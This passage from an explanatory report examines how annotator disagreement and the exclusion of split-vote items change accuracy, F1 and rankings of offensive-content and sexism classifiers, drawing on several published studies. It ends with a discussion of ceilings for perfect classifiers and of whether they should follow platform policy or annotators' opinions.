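| Llama 3 70B | 91.4% | 74.5% | 58.0% | 76.9% | 14.5 |
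| Claude 3.5 | 92.6% | 76.4% | 60.0% | 78.6% | 14.0 |
| GPT-4o | 94.0% | 80.7% | 59.9% | 80.4% | 13.6 |

The gap is similar for all twelve language models, between 11.7 and 14.5 points, although their accuracy on unanimous tweets ranges from 79% to 94%. GPT-4o beat GPT-3.5 by 15 points on unanimous tweets and by 18 points on 4–1 tweets, but by less than six points on 3–2 tweets. A program that never flagged anything would be right on 54.6% of the 3–2 tweets, slightly more than GPT-3.5 got right.

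Lu and colleagues take this as a sign that language models lack the nuanced reasoning needed for subjective cases, and that making them larger doesn't fix this. But the labels could explain much of the pattern. If about 60% of people would agree with the typical 3–2 label, a model that gives the more common opinion can't score much above 60%. Lu and colleagues defend the labels by citing a manual review of 2,570 disputed tweets from the collection, which found annotation errors in only 12. But five careful annotators can still produce a 3–2 result that another five would reverse, as happened with about a third of the 3–2 tweets from OffensEval.

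Newer models have since replaced all twelve, and nobody appears to have repeated the test on these tweets with current ones. A newer model could widen or narrow the gap by a few points, mainly through its score on the 4–1 tweets, where there was more room to improve.

### A flat F1 that hides a large gap

GPT-3.5 appears to have almost no gap when measured by F1, which is 0.64 on unanimous tweets and 0.63 on both 4–1 and 3–2 tweets, but its accuracy falls by 25 points. Its false alarms explain the difference. The published accuracy, F1 and label counts are enough to calculate how many offensive tweets each model caught and how many inoffensive ones it wrongly flagged.

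| Agreement level | GPT-3.5: F1 | Offensive tweets caught | Inoffensive tweets flagged | GPT-4o: F1 | Offensive tweets caught | Inoffensive tweets flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 of 5 | 0.64 | 98% | 25% | 0.85 | 91% | 5% |
| 4 of 5 | 0.63 | 92% | 54% | 0.75 | 80% | 19% |
| 3 of 5 | 0.63 | 87% | 73% | 0.57 | 59% | 39% |

GPT-3.5 flagged a quarter of the inoffensive tweets in the unanimous group and nearly three quarters of those in the 3–2 group. Its precision was still close to 0.5 in both, because offensive tweets make up only 19% of the unanimous group and 45% of the 3–2 group. If offensive tweets had made up 45% of both groups, its F1 would have been 0.86 on unanimous tweets and 0.63 on 3–2 tweets. The Trento team's balancing prevents this distortion, but Lu and colleagues used the whole collection unbalanced.

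GPT-3.5 even appears to beat GPT-4o on 3–2 tweets, by 0.63 to 0.57. Flagging every one of those tweets would score 0.62.

Over-flagging was also common among the other models. Lu and colleagues report 45.8% accuracy on tweets that annotators had cleared by 3 votes to 2, so the models flagged more than half of them.

### Whether training or examples help

Lu and colleagues also trained Llama 3 8B on 1,800 tweets from each agreement level of the collection. Training on all three levels raised its accuracy on the test tweets from 85.2% to 96.0% for unanimous votes, from 66.5% to 85.8% for 4–1 votes, and from 54.1% to 64.4% for 3–2 votes. The gold–silver gap fell from 14.3 points to 11.8. Training therefore removed part of the difficulty with disputed tweets, presumably because the model learned how these annotators tended to judge borderline cases. Even so, 64.4% is the highest accuracy any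 model mentioned here reached on 3–2 tweets.

Disputed tweets were also more useful for training than they had been with BERT. The table compares training sets by overall accuracy on the test tweets.

| Training tweets for Llama 3 8B | Number | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 70.9% |
| 5 of 5 | 1,800 | 75.8% |
| 4 of 5 | 1,800 | 77.0% |
| 3 of 5 | 1,800 | 74.0% |
| 5 of 5 and 4 of 5 | 3,600 | 80.3% |
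| 4 of 5 and 3 of 5 | 3,600 | 82.5% |
| All three levels | 5,400 | 84.2% |

The largest training set produced the best results, which may be due to its size. But among the sets of 3,600, the one without unanimously labeled tweets did better than the one without tweets that split annotators 3–2, the reverse of the result for BERT. Whether a developer should discard split votes from the training data thus seems to depend on the model.

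Lu and colleagues improved GPT-4o's accuracy without further training by putting a few labeled tweets in its instructions. One pair of tweets, one offensive and one inoffensive, raised accuracy from 80.1% to about 81%, and the agreement level they came from made little difference. Two pairs from different levels raised it to as much as 83.9%, and in that case accuracy on the 3–2 tweets rose from 60.9% to 63.6%.

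*Majority Vote Silences Minority Values* (2026) compared three other training methods on posts near the boundary between hateful and merely offensive, and none recovered the lost accuracy.

### Whether a model can tell that a tweet is disputed

Poor accuracy on disputed tweets would matter less if a model showed low confidence on them, because a platform could send those tweets to a person. Lu and colleagues tested this by having each model classify every tweet five times, with more randomness in its answers each time. They treated the share of "offensive" answers as the model's confidence and compared it with the share of annotators who had voted "offensive".

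The average squared difference between GPT-4o's confidence and the annotators' votes was 0.05 on unanimous tweets and 0.19 on 3–2 tweets. A model that split its answers evenly on every 3–2 tweet would score 0.01, since the annotators' share is always 0.4 or 0.6. A model as accurate as GPT-4o that gave the same answer all five times would score 0.24. GPT-4o's answers therefore varied on some of these tweets, but it was much closer to giving the same answer every time than to matching the annotators' near-even split. Of the training sets used for Llama 3 8B, the one with only 3–2 tweets brought its confidence closest to the annotators' votes on such tweets, with a squared difference of 0.17, but gave the lowest overall accuracy.

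Lai and colleagues tested four Qwen and Llama models on four moderation datasets and found that the models became less certain as annotators disagreed more. However, the larger models were more confident than the smaller ones when they gave an answer that no annotator had chosen. Uncertainty can therefore help find disputed items, but a platform that relies on it will miss some cases where the model is furthest from human opinion.

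### What a hard test set does to the score

Using the Trento team's estimate of ordinary traffic, we can estimate how much a test set full of disputed tweets distorts a score. This assumes that GPT-4o correctly and wrongly flags tweets at the rates given above for each agreement level, and that only the mix of tweets changes.

| | The collection | Estimated mix of the 400,000 tweets |
|---|---|---|
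| Tweets with split votes | 57.8% | 31.5% |
| Offensive tweets | 31.3% | 11.4% |
| Gold accuracy | 94.0% | 94.4% |
| Silver accuracy | 80.4% | 87.5% |
| Gold F1 | 0.85 | 0.62 |
| Silver F1 | 0.70 | 0.58 |

Dropping disputed tweets raises accuracy by 13.6 points in the collection but would raise it by only 6.9 in ordinary traffic, where fewer tweets are disputed. GPT-4o's accuracy is lower on the collection than it would be in ordinary traffic, but its F1 is higher, because offensive tweets are nearly three times as common in the collection and false alarms therefore reduce precision less. Reporting scores separately for each agreement level and label avoids this problem, since a platform can weight them to match its own traffic.

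Some test sets deliberately include many more borderline cases. *PluriHarms* (Li, Mire and colleagues, 2026) uses 150 chatbot prompts, selected from prompts that a language model wrote at eleven levels of harm. The middle three levels make up 64% of the set, and the two extremes only 2%. A hundred people then rated every prompt from 0 to 100.

WildGuard, a guard model, did badly on this set. On a scale from 0 to 1, its safe-or-unsafe verdicts differed from the average human rating by 0.40, slightly more than random guesses did (0.39). Its probabilities differed by 0.36, and the general-purpose model GPT-4.1 by 0.26. However, a yes-or-no verdict on a prompt that people rate at 0.5 is off by 0.5 either way. The result is a reason for caution about using such verdicts on borderline prompts, but it is weak evidence of WildGuard's accuracy on typical ones. Li and colleagues did not break the errors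 down by agreement level, so their results don't give a gold–silver gap. Such breakdowns are hard to find for guard models.

### Images

With photographs of ordinary objects, the gap may be very small. *Does Model Uncertainty Track Human Ambiguity?* (2026) examined 10,000 small images from CIFAR-10H, a dataset of animals and vehicles with many human votes per image. People disagreed about 6,435 of them, so a gold set would leave out nearly two thirds of the images. On 5,044 of the disputed images (78%), all the models gave the same answer, and most of the models were wrong on only eight. The error rate on the other 1,391 is probably higher, because the models found those images harder.

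Results for facial expressions fall between those for ordinary objects and offensive tweets. On FER+, a set of photographs of faces, people disagreed about 2,571 of 3,572 images, and most of the models misclassified 600 of those (23%). Results probably differ across these tasks because people disagree for different reasons. A blurry photograph of a frog still shows a frog, and when many people vote, one careless click is enough to break unanimity. The majority is then almost certainly right, and a good classifier can match it. When people label a facial expression or an insult in a tweet, the minority may have seen the same thing as the majority and judged it differently.

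## When the test set decides which classifier looks better

Platforms and researchers often choose between classifiers by their test scores. Dropping split votes raises some classifiers' scores more than others, so the classifier that scores best on the gold set may not score best on the silver set.

### The condition for a reversal

Suppose classifier B is more accurate on unanimous items and classifier A is more accurate on split-vote items. B leads on the gold set. On the silver set, each lead counts in proportion to the share of items behind it, so A comes out ahead if

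(1 − u) × (A's lead on split-vote items) > u × (B's lead on unanimous items),

where u is again the share of unanimous items.

The invented classifier from the ten-comment example, here called B, gets five of the six unanimous comments right and two of the four split-vote comments. An invented rival, A, gets only four of the unanimous comments right but all four of the split-vote comments. B wins on the gold set by 0.83 to 0.67, and A wins on the silver set by 0.80 to 0.70. The ranking changes because A's lead on split-vote comments is worth 0.4 × 0.50 = 0.20 on the silver set, while B's lead on unanimous comments is worth only 0.6 × 0.17 = 0.10.

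The ranking reverses only if A's lead on the disputed items is more than u ÷ (1 − u) times B's lead on the unanimous items, where u is the share of items that are unanimous. If half the items are unanimous, A's lead only has to be larger than B's. In HateDay, where all three annotators agreed on 93.4% of tweets, it would have to be about 14 times as large. Reversals are therefore most likely when a dataset has many split votes and the classifiers have similar scores.

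### A narrow reversal on HateXplain

Three crowdworkers labeled each of the 20,148 posts in HateXplain as hate speech, offensive or normal, and about half the posts have split votes. *Majority Vote Silences Minority Values* compares three versions of BERT trained on this dataset. The first learned from the majority labels, and the second learned from the share of votes each label received. The third had a separate output for each of 106 annotators and averaged those outputs to make its prediction.

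| Accuracy on | Majority labels | Vote shares | One output per annotator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unanimous posts | 80.1% | 80.2% | 82.6% |
| Split-vote posts | 57.9% | 57.7% | 54.5% |
| All posts | 69.1% | 69.1% | 68.8% |

The per-annotator model is the best of the three on unanimous posts and the worst on the others. Restricting the test to unanimous posts raises the majority-label model's score by 11.0 points and the per-annotator model's by 13.8, moving the per-annotator model from last place to first.

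The study reports a test set of 1,892 posts, but its counts for the three labels add up to 1,924, which fits the overall scores better. With that total and 950 split-vote posts, the share of unanimous posts, u, is 0.506. The majority-label model's lead on split-vote posts contributes 0.494 × 0.034 = 0.017, and the per-annotator model's lead on unanimous posts contributes 0.506 × 0.025 = 0.013, so the condition holds narrowly. The per-annotator model gets about 24 more unanimous posts right than the majority-label model, and about 32 fewer split-vote posts.

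A difference of eight posts in 1,924 is practically a tie, and the study's significance tests don't compare the models' overall performance. On the gold set, one model leads by 2.5 points, which is a weaker result than a change of winner. Even that lead could be due to chance. If exactly one model was right on more than about 150 of the 974 unanimous posts, a difference of 24 posts would be within the range expected from chance.

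The study also gives each model's accuracy on split-vote posts whose majority label was hate speech or offensive. Subtraction gives the figures for normal posts.

| Majority label | Unanimous posts | Split-vote posts | Majority-label model, split votes | Per-annotator model, split votes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hate speech | 294 | 300 | 74% | 76% |
| Offensive | 176 | 372 | 45% | 25% |
| Normal | 504 | 278 | 57% | 71% |

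On split-vote posts, the per-annotator model does better on hate speech and much better on normal posts, but it scores lower overall because it does so badly on offensive posts. These make up 39% of the split-vote posts but only 18% of the unanimous ones. If the split-vote posts had the same mix of labels as the unanimous posts, the per-annotator model would score higher on them too, by about 64% to 60%.

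The reversal therefore seems to come mostly from the mix of labels. The gold set leaves out two thirds of the offensive posts, and this model's main weakness is with offensive posts. That weakness would be easy to miss on the gold set, but it would matter to a platform that removes hate speech and only hides offensive posts behind a warning.

The models also differ in how confident they are when wrong. On 405 of the split-vote posts, annotators split only between hate speech and offensive. When the majority-label model mislabeled one of these, it gave the wrong label an average probability of 0.710, compared with 0.648 for the model that learned from vote shares and 0.495 for the per-annotator model. A gold set contains none of these posts, so it can't be used to measure this difference.

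*Majority Vote Silences Minority Values* calls the per-annotator model "appropriately uncertain" on such posts. That may be too generous, because averaging 106 outputs that don't always agree tends to lower confidence on every post, including the ones the model gets right. Finding out whether the model's confidence could help a platform decide which posts to send to a person would require comparing its confidence in right and wrong answers.

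### Gold sets favour confident predictions

Training on vote shares made almost no difference on HateXplain, where the study scored only the final label, but it made a large difference for Bazaid and Zubiaga, who also scored how well their models predicted the votes. Using MuDAS, their dataset of Arabic YouTube comments, they trained two small Arabic BERT-type models, AraBERT and MARBERT, once on majority labels and once on vote shares. They tested the models on 1,347 comments, 30.7% of which had split votes.

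For each comment, the error is twice the difference between the predicted and actual share of "sexist" votes. A model that predicts a share of 95% has an error of 0.10 if all three annotators called the comment sexist and 0.57 if only two did. A model that predicts 75% has errors of 0.50 and 0.17 in the same two cases, so it is worse when the annotators agree and better when they are split. The next table shows how much the average error changed with vote-share training.

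| Model | Unanimous comments | Split-vote comments | All comments |
|---|---|---|---|
| MARBERT | +0.104 | −0.258 | −0.007 |
| AraBERT | +0.078 | −0.214 | −0.011 |

Vote-share training brought both models closer to the annotators on split-vote comments and moved them further away on unanimous ones. Over the whole test set, the two effects almost cancel out, and neither difference is statistically clear. The models trained on majority labels are clearly better on unanimous comments, so someone who used only a gold set would reject vote-share training. Yet it did no measurable harm on the silver set and may well be preferable for disputed comments.

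This is stronger evidence than the HateXplain example because the differences within each group are well outside what sampling error would produce. The cause is also more general, because the share of votes in a gold set is always 0% or 100%, so hedging can only hurt a model's score unless its answer would otherwise have been wrong.

The effect depends on the metric, though. When Bazaid and Zubiaga turned the predictions into yes-or-no labels and compared macro-F1, they found no clear difference between vote-share and majority-label training for either model on any of their test sets.

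### Similar scores, opposite errors

Bazaid and Zubiaga also tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Terra. They gave it the annotators' definition of sexism and 24 labeled examples but no further training. Its macro-F1 was 0.799, compared with 0.771 for AraBERT trained on majority labels. The 95% confidence interval for the difference, which accounts for chance in the selection of test comments, ran from 0.003 to 0.053.

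The test set included 90 of the clear-cut comments that had served as hidden checks on the annotators. When Bazaid and Zubiaga removed them, the difference fell only from 0.028 to 0.024, but the interval now ran from −0.004 to 0.051, which includes zero. The estimate hardly moved, so the two models may still differ, but a finding of significance can depend on whether a test set includes a few dozen easy comments. The wording of the prompt mattered more. With a gender-neutral definition of sexism and no examples, GPT-5.6 Terra scored 0.747, which is below AraBERT.

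The models make different mistakes. GPT-5.6 Terra wrongly flagged an average of 206 of the 776 comments that the majority considered not sexist, and missed 64 of the 571 sexist ones. AraBERT's published scores imply roughly 125 false alarms and 155 misses.

| | GPT-5.6 Terra | AraBERT (approximate) |
|---|---|---|
| Sexist comments caught | 89% | 73% |
| Other comments flagged | 27% | 16% |
| Total errors | 270 | 280 |

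GPT-5.6 Terra is the better choice if a miss is twice as bad as a false alarm, and AraBERT is better if a false alarm is twice as bad as a miss.

Across the four test sets, GPT-5.6 Terra and the two Arabic models got 30–45% of split-vote comments wrong, compared with 9–23% of unanimous ones. GPT-5.6 Terra was most often wrong when one of three annotators had called a comment sexist, and it flagged 51–59% of those comments, while the Arabic models were most often wrong when two of three had, and missed 31–56%.

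Some of these differences would remain on a gold set. One coder sorted 245 of the errors by type. Of 89 false alarms that only GPT-5.6 Terra raised, 35 were on comments giving religious or modesty advice, such as one telling a "sister" that the hijab is an obligation. All three annotators had called 23 of those 35 not sexist. Another 22 false alarms were on neutral debate about gender roles, money or law. Of 73 sexist comments that only the Arabic models missed, 21 contained a generalisation about women inside a longer story and 20 prescribed gender roles, often in a friendly tone. The annotators had been unanimous on 35 of the 73. Because the coder looked only at errors, these counts don't show how often the models get each type of comment right.

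Who the annotators are also affects the two models' scores differently. The next table compares the models with each of the three Moroccan annotators, using a version of AraBERT trained only on Moroccan comments.

| Moroccan annotator | Comments the annotator called sexist | Agreement with AraBERT | Agreement with GPT-5.6 Terra |
|---|---|---|---|
| A1 | 34.8% | 75.5% | 73.1% |
| A2 | 53.3% | 76.3% | 83.0% |
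| A3 | 54.0% | 75.3% | 84.5% |

A2 and A3 can outvote A1, and on the majority labels GPT-5.6 Terra easily beats AraBERT, with a macro-F1 of 0.837 to 0.776. AraBERT is slightly more accurate when only A1's labels are used. If two people on the panel had labeled the same comments as A1 did, a different classifier might have won.

The share of sexist comments also affects the comparison. It is 42% in this test set because the researchers oversampled them. If it were 10%, and both models caught sexist comments and raised false alarms at the same rates as before, F1 for the sexist class would be about 0.42 for GPT-5.6 Terra and 0.46 for AraBERT. This reversal isn't certain, because both models would probably raise fewer false alarms in ordinary traffic, where more comments have nothing to do with gender. But because it is possible, a lead of 0.028 on an enriched test set is weak evidence for which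 model a platform should use.

### One competition, three rankings

In a 2023 competition, the ranking of teams changed with the way organisers treated disagreement between annotators. *Overview of EXIST 2023* (Plaza, Carrillo-de-Albornoz and colleagues, 2023) describes the contest, in which teams built systems to detect sexism in English and Spanish tweets. Six annotators labelled each of the 2,076 test tweets. Teams could submit yes-or-no labels, probabilities or both, and the organisers scored them in three ways. A team called Mario took the top three places in one ranking and 14th to 16th in another.

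| Systems submitted | Organisers compared this with | Test tweets | Places of Mario's three entries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes-or-no labels | Majority labels | 1,807 | 1st to 3rd |
| Yes-or-no labels | Vote shares | 2,076 | 1st to 3rd |
| Probabilities | Vote shares | 2,076 | 14th to 16th |

When the organisers compared yes-or-no labels with the vote shares (the middle row), Mario still beat every other team, and the top five entries kept the same order. Mario fell only when the organisers scored its probabilities. These results rule out a simple version of the explanation that Mario's system was good at finding the majority's answer and bad at handling disagreement.

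Those probabilities were likely too extreme. Mario's entries scored between 1.85 and 1.95 on cross-entropy, a measure of error that heavily penalises confident mistakes. Lower is better, and a program that answered 50% for every tweet would have scored 1. The winner of the probability ranking, from a team called SINAI, scored 0.80 but came 11th on majority labels.

Another team, roh-neil, fell even further, from 4th, 5th and 10th place with yes-or-no labels to between 49th and 51st with probabilities. Its probabilities scored worse than calling every tweet "not sexist". A formatting mistake seems more likely than an inability to deal with disagreement. CIC-SDS.KN, which trained its model on the share of annotators who answered yes, did well in both formats. Its best two entries came 6th and 7th with labels and 5th and 6th with probabilities.

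None of the three rankings used a gold set. The majority-label ranking used a silver set, which left out only the 269 tweets with tied votes and kept every tweet with a 4–2 or 5–1 vote. So EXIST doesn't show how the systems would have ranked if the organisers had dropped every tweet with a split vote, but it does show that the form of a system's output can affect its rank more than the choice between majority labels and vote shares.

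### Scores from different benchmarks

All the comparisons so far tested every classifier on the same items. People also compare scores from different benchmarks, as when one developer reports 90% on one test set and a competitor reports 82% on another. If only one of the benchmarks leaves out items with split votes, the worse classifier can get the higher score, even if both benchmarks would rank the two classifiers in the same order.

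In Lu and colleagues' results on the Trento tweets, Claude 3.5 beat GPT-3.5 by 13.6 points on the gold set, which contains only the unanimous tweets, and by 11.5 points on the silver set, which contains all of them. But GPT-3.5 was right about 79.0% of the gold set, and Claude 3.5 was right about 78.6% of the silver set. If one benchmark had published only the first score and another only the second, GPT-3.5 would have looked slightly better.

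The gap between gold and silver scores varies too much to correct for by subtracting a standard amount. It was 12 to 14 points for language models on the Trento tweets, 11 to 14 for the three HateXplain models, and about six for AraBERT and GPT-5.6 Terra on the Arabic comments. Knowing the share of unanimous items still leaves a wide range of possible silver scores. If a classifier scores 90% on a gold set that contains 70% of the original items, its silver accuracy could be anything from 63%, if it got every split-vote item wrong, to 93%, if it got them all right.

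MuDAS includes Arabic comments on which annotators disagreed, but Bazaid and Zubiaga mention an earlier dataset of 3,798 Algerian YouTube comments whose makers kept only those on which all three annotators agreed. A classifier that scored a few points higher on the Algerian comments than AraBERT did on MuDAS would not necessarily be better, because AraBERT would gain about six points if MuDAS dropped its split votes.

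Two gold sets aren't necessarily comparable either. In the earlier vote model, a gold set contains fewer borderline comments when more people vote, so the same rule produces an easier test. The proportion of disputed posts also depends on how the dataset makers collected the posts, which helps explain why the OffensEval entries scored so much higher than BERT did in *Agreeing to Disagree*.

If both benchmarks include results for the same older classifier, a reader can at least compare each new classifier's lead over it. On the Trento tweets, GPT-4o's lead over GPT-3.5 was 15.0 points on gold and 13.3 on silver, so the lead changed much less than the scores did. This won't always work, because on HateXplain the lead changed sign. Running both classifiers on the same items and counting the same votes is more reliable.

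### When a ranking survives

In *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems in the Absence of Gold Labels*, Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues (2025) studied how researchers choose language models to stand in for human raters. They proved that two scoring methods can rank some pair of models differently unless one score always rises and falls with the other. Gold and silver accuracy don't always rise and fall together, because a classifier can improve on split-vote items without changing its gold score.

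Many rankings stay the same when disputed examples are left out. A classifier that is more accurate on both unanimous and split-vote items is more accurate on any mixture of them. GPT-3.5, Llama 3 8B, Llama 3 70B, Claude 3.5 and GPT-4o finish in the same order on the gold and silver versions of the Trento tweets, since the differences between them are fairly large and mostly favor the same models at every level of agreement. GPT-5.6 Terra also appears to be slightly more accurate than AraBERT on both groups of Arabic comments, so dropping the split votes there would probably not change which one is more accurate.

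F1 is less predictable because the weights of unanimous-vote and split-vote items in the overall F1 depend partly on how many items the classifier flags. These weights can therefore differ between two classifiers on the same test set. Suppose a test set has 100 harmful items with unanimous votes, 100 harmful items with split votes and plenty of safe items in both groups.

| | Classifier A | Classifier B |
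|---|---|---|
| Unanimous: harmful items caught, false alarms | 80, 0 | 98, 25 |
| Unanimous: F1 | 0.89 | 0.88 |
| Split votes: harmful items caught, false alarms | 80, 120 | 36, 4 |
| Split votes: F1 | 0.53 | 0.51 |
| All items: F1 | 0.67 | 0.74 |

A has the higher F1 in both groups but the lower F1 overall. It flags 200 split-vote items, compared with only 40 for B, so its poor score on those items weighs heavily in its overall F1. Comparing the counts of caught items and false alarms within each group avoids this confusion.

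Unreliable labels distort rankings less than scores. Suppose a share q of the split-vote labels match the population's view, and the classifiers' mistakes are independent of which labels are wrong. With two possible labels, a true lead of d points on these items will then average (2q − 1) × d points when measured. If q is 0.6, a true lead of 10 points shrinks to two. The better classifier still leads on average, but detecting that lead takes a much larger test set. The shrinkage can also shift a silver ranking in favour of the classifier that is better on unanimous items, because leads on those items shrink much less.

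Guerdan and colleagues found something similar in simulations. Even a 30% error rate among human raters usually had only a modest effect on which model ranked best, because every model was scored against the same faulty labels. They also found exceptions. In moderation, one likely exception is a classifier trained on labels from the same people who labeled the test set. It may learn their habits, including their mistakes, and gain an advantage over a classifier that wasn't trained on their labels.

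In the same simulations, rankings were less reliable when raters considered more than one answer reasonable but had to pick one. If raters usually choose "safe" in these cases and a model usually chooses "harmful", the model will lose many points even where it and the raters would rate both answers as reasonable. The models that matched the majority label most often then did not reliably make the best decisions about what to allow or suppress. GPT-5.6 Terra tended to flag comments that only one annotator in three called sexist. This could partly reflect a difference in which reasonable answer gets picked, but Bazaid and Zubiaga did not ask annotators whether both answers were acceptable.

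Guerdan and colleagues then compared five language models on Civil Comments, a collection of online comments with toxicity ratings. The raters had to choose one answer, so nobody knows how many of those who did not choose "toxic" would have accepted it as reasonable. The researchers tried several assumptions about that share and checked which model best reproduced the raters' decisions about whether to suppress a comment under each one. Claude 3.5 Sonnet was best if at most 20% of those raters would have accepted "toxic", and Mistral Small was best if 30% or 40% would. Ranking the models by how often they matched the majority label put Claude 3.5 Sonnet first under every assumption.

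## How well a perfect classifier could do

A classifier that gave each of the ten invented comments its majority label would score 100% on the silver test set. It would match only 26 of the 30 votes cast by annotators A, B and C, or 87%, because four votes went against the majority. No classifier that gives one answer per comment could do better, since any label for a disputed comment, such as the sarcastic comment 7, contradicts at least one annotator. A silver set includes these comments but counts only the majority label as correct, so the score doesn't reflect the outvoted annotators' disagreement.

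The 87% figure is too low if some of the four dissenting votes were slips. Gordon and colleagues devised the disagreement deconvolution to allow for slips. It scores a classifier against each person's stable opinion, the label that person would choose most often if they judged the same item many times, attentively and without remembering earlier answers.

### From repeated items to a flip rate

The method starts with items that the same person labeled twice. Suppose that each answer departs from the person's stable opinion with probability f, the flip rate. With two possible labels, a person's two answers differ when exactly one of them is a flip. The rate of self-disagreement, r, is therefore 2f(1 − f), and solving for f gives

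f = (1 − √(1 − 2r)) ÷ 2.

If people contradict themselves on 18% of repeated items, f = (1 − √0.64) ÷ 2 = 0.10.

The next step corrects the votes. Let s be the share of people whose stable opinion is "harmful". The observed share of "harmful" votes, v, includes people who hold that opinion and vote for it, plus people who hold the opposite opinion and flip, so v = s(1 − f) + (1 − s)f. Rearranging gives

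s = (v − f) ÷ (1 − 2f).

With a flip rate of 0.10, the correction changes a 60–40 vote to 62.5–37.5, since (0.60 − 0.10) ÷ 0.80 = 0.625. The best single decision about that item therefore satisfies 62.5% of people. The correction raises the majority's share because random slips pull any uneven vote toward 50–50. If the minority's share is smaller than the flip rate, the formula gives a negative number for it, which Gordon and colleagues replace with zero, so a 95–5 vote counts as unanimous.

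Very few datasets have enough repeated judgments to calculate a flip rate for each person and item, so Gordon and colleagues pool items with similar votes. Their main example, the Jigsaw toxicity dataset, has 1.8 million online comments, each judged by four to ten people, and includes 100,696 repeated judgments. They sorted the comments into 20 groups by the share of "toxic" votes and calculated one flip rate per group. Where 55–60% of votes were "toxic", people contradicted themselves 29.1% of the time, which gives a flip rate of 17.6%. The formula adjusts a 6–4 vote in that group to about 65–35.

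Finally, they draw ten opinions per comment at random from the corrected shares and score the classifier's single answer against all ten. The method works with accuracy, precision, recall or AUC.

They checked the method on 2,662 cases in which someone had judged the same comment at least three times, treating that person's most frequent answer as their stable opinion. Correcting a single vote per person brought accuracy 27% closer to the value measured against those opinions, and AUC 36% closer, so most of the distortion from slips remained.

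### When nobody labeled anything twice

Many datasets have no repeated items. For these, Gordon and colleagues use singular value decomposition (SVD), a technique from recommender systems. SVD predicts each annotator's label from the labels of people who tend to vote the same way, much as a film service predicts a customer's ratings from those of customers with similar tastes. A perfect predictor of stable opinions would be wrong only when an annotator's label differed from their own stable opinion, so its error rate would equal the flip rate.

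A real predictor can also easily get an annotator's unusual but consistent views wrong, and the method then counts those views as slips. To limit this problem, Gordon and colleagues measure the predictor's error on its training data, which is normally bad practice because the result is too optimistic. On the Jigsaw data this gave a flip rate of 0.163, compared with 0.222 on held-out data and 0.122 from repeated items.

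Gordon and colleagues could compare the fallback with repeated items on two datasets, and the fallback gave a higher ceiling on both. The ideal AUC on Jigsaw was 0.81 instead of 0.73, and the ideal accuracy on a set of web pages rated for adult content was 83.5% instead of 79.5%. A developer could choose the fallback to get a more flattering result, so Gordon and colleagues recommend that competitions fix such settings in advance.

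### Ceilings for five tasks

The next table gives the scores of an ideal classifier that assigns every item its majority label. Against majority labels, it would score 100% on all five tasks.

| Task | Metric | Against raw votes | Against corrected votes | Source of flip rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Toxicity of comments (Jigsaw) | ROC AUC | 0.70 | 0.73 | Repeated items |
| Credibility of 50 articles | Accuracy | 49.1% | 62.6% | SVD |
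| Adult content on web pages | Accuracy | 79.1% | 79.5% | Repeated items |
| Meaning of an ambiguous word | Accuracy | 98.7% | 99.7% | SVD |
| Ordinary objects in images (CIFAR-10H) | Accuracy | 90.1% | 91.1% | SVD |

People nearly always agree on whether "java" refers to coffee or a programming language, so a perfect classifier loses almost nothing on that task. It loses nine points on photographs of animals and vehicles, and 20 or more on the adult content and credibility tasks.

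Gordon and colleagues summarize the toxicity result as a fall from 0.95 to 0.73, but these scores belong to two different classifiers. The best published model had an AUC of 0.95 against majority labels, while 0.73 is the ideal classifier's AUC against individual opinions. Stanford HAI's *Why AI Struggles To Recognize Toxic Speech on Social Media* (2021) first correctly describes 0.73 as a maximum, but later as a score that existing models had achieved. Gordon and colleagues also tested one real model, built on a popular design from a public competition, and its AUC fell from 0.973 to 0.726.

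The 0.73 ceiling applies only to classifiers that answer yes or no. Such a classifier's AUC is the average of its recall and the share of safe labels it leaves unflagged. The ideal classifier's recall was 0.494, so its AUC could not have exceeded 0.747, even if it left every safe label unflagged. On the ten invented comments, majority labels have an AUC of 0.86 against the 30 individual votes, but using the share of "harmful" votes as a score raises it to 0.94. Some of the drop from 0.95 to 0.73 therefore comes from allowing only yes-or-no answers. Gordon and colleagues would defend that format on the ground that a platform must ultimately keep a comment or remove it.

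Precision and recall describe that decision better. The ideal classifier's recall of 0.494 means that about half of all "toxic" opinions concern comments that most people consider acceptable. The real model had almost the same recall, 0.499, but its precision was 0.514, compared with 0.774 for the ideal classifier. The real model could still improve a lot, although its AUC was within 0.01 of the supposed ceiling.

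The number of voters also affects the ceiling, because the ideal classifier copies the majority of the same votes used to score it. If opinion on a comment is evenly divided, any decision agrees with only half the population. But among three voters drawn from that population, the majority holds at least two of the three votes, and 75% of the votes on average. The ceiling is therefore too high when few people vote on each item, and correcting for slips doesn't fix that.

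### A platform's policy and its users' opinions

A platform could object that it wants its classifier to apply its policy, whether or not the average user agrees. On this view, a post either breaks the rules or doesn't, and a split vote means only that the post is hard to judge. Agreement with individual annotators would then be the wrong target, and a low ceiling on that agreement would be no reason to give up on the classifier.

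Gordon and colleagues argue that toxicity classifiers should make decisions consistent with a community's values, and that developers should know how many people will reject those decisions. A majority label doesn't show this number, and writing stricter rules may not reduce it. Gordon told Stanford HAI that precise definitions can lead annotators to suppress their real views and give the "right" answer. Annotators would then agree more often, but users would be no happier.

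Their standard has a political drawback, which they acknowledge. Each annotator gets one vote, so a classifier can raise its score most easily by matching the largest group's opinions. If an insult targets a group that makes up 5% of the annotators, ignoring that group's opinions lowers accuracy by at most five points. The annotators may also differ from the platform's users, in which case even a perfect estimate of the annotators' opinions would misrepresent those of the users.

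In *Principled Evaluation with Human Labels*, Resnick, Kong and colleagues (2021) suggest choosing between the two standards by asking whether each item has an objectively correct answer and whether a mistake does the same harm on an obvious item as on a borderline one. They recommend scoring the classifier against one person at a time and averaging the results if correctness is a matter of opinion, or if the platform believes its policy settles every case but cares more about mistakes on clear-cut posts.

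For platforms that believe each item has a correct answer and consider all mistakes equally bad, Resnick and colleagues recommend obtaining the correct answers for at least a sample of items, as a hospital can confirm a scan with a biopsy. On a platform, the people who wrote the policy might rule on those items. Ordinary votes are a poor substitute. If 90% of the human labels are correct, a perfect classifier would score 90% against them. A classifier that repeated every human mistake and made an equal number of its own would also score 90%, although its true accuracy would be only 80%.

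Scores against majority labels can exaggerate how often a classifier agrees with people. Suppose that 60% of people consider each post in a test set harmful, and a classifier flags every post. It agrees with 60% of people on each post, but it would score about 65% against the majority of three annotators and close to 100% against the majority of a very large panel.

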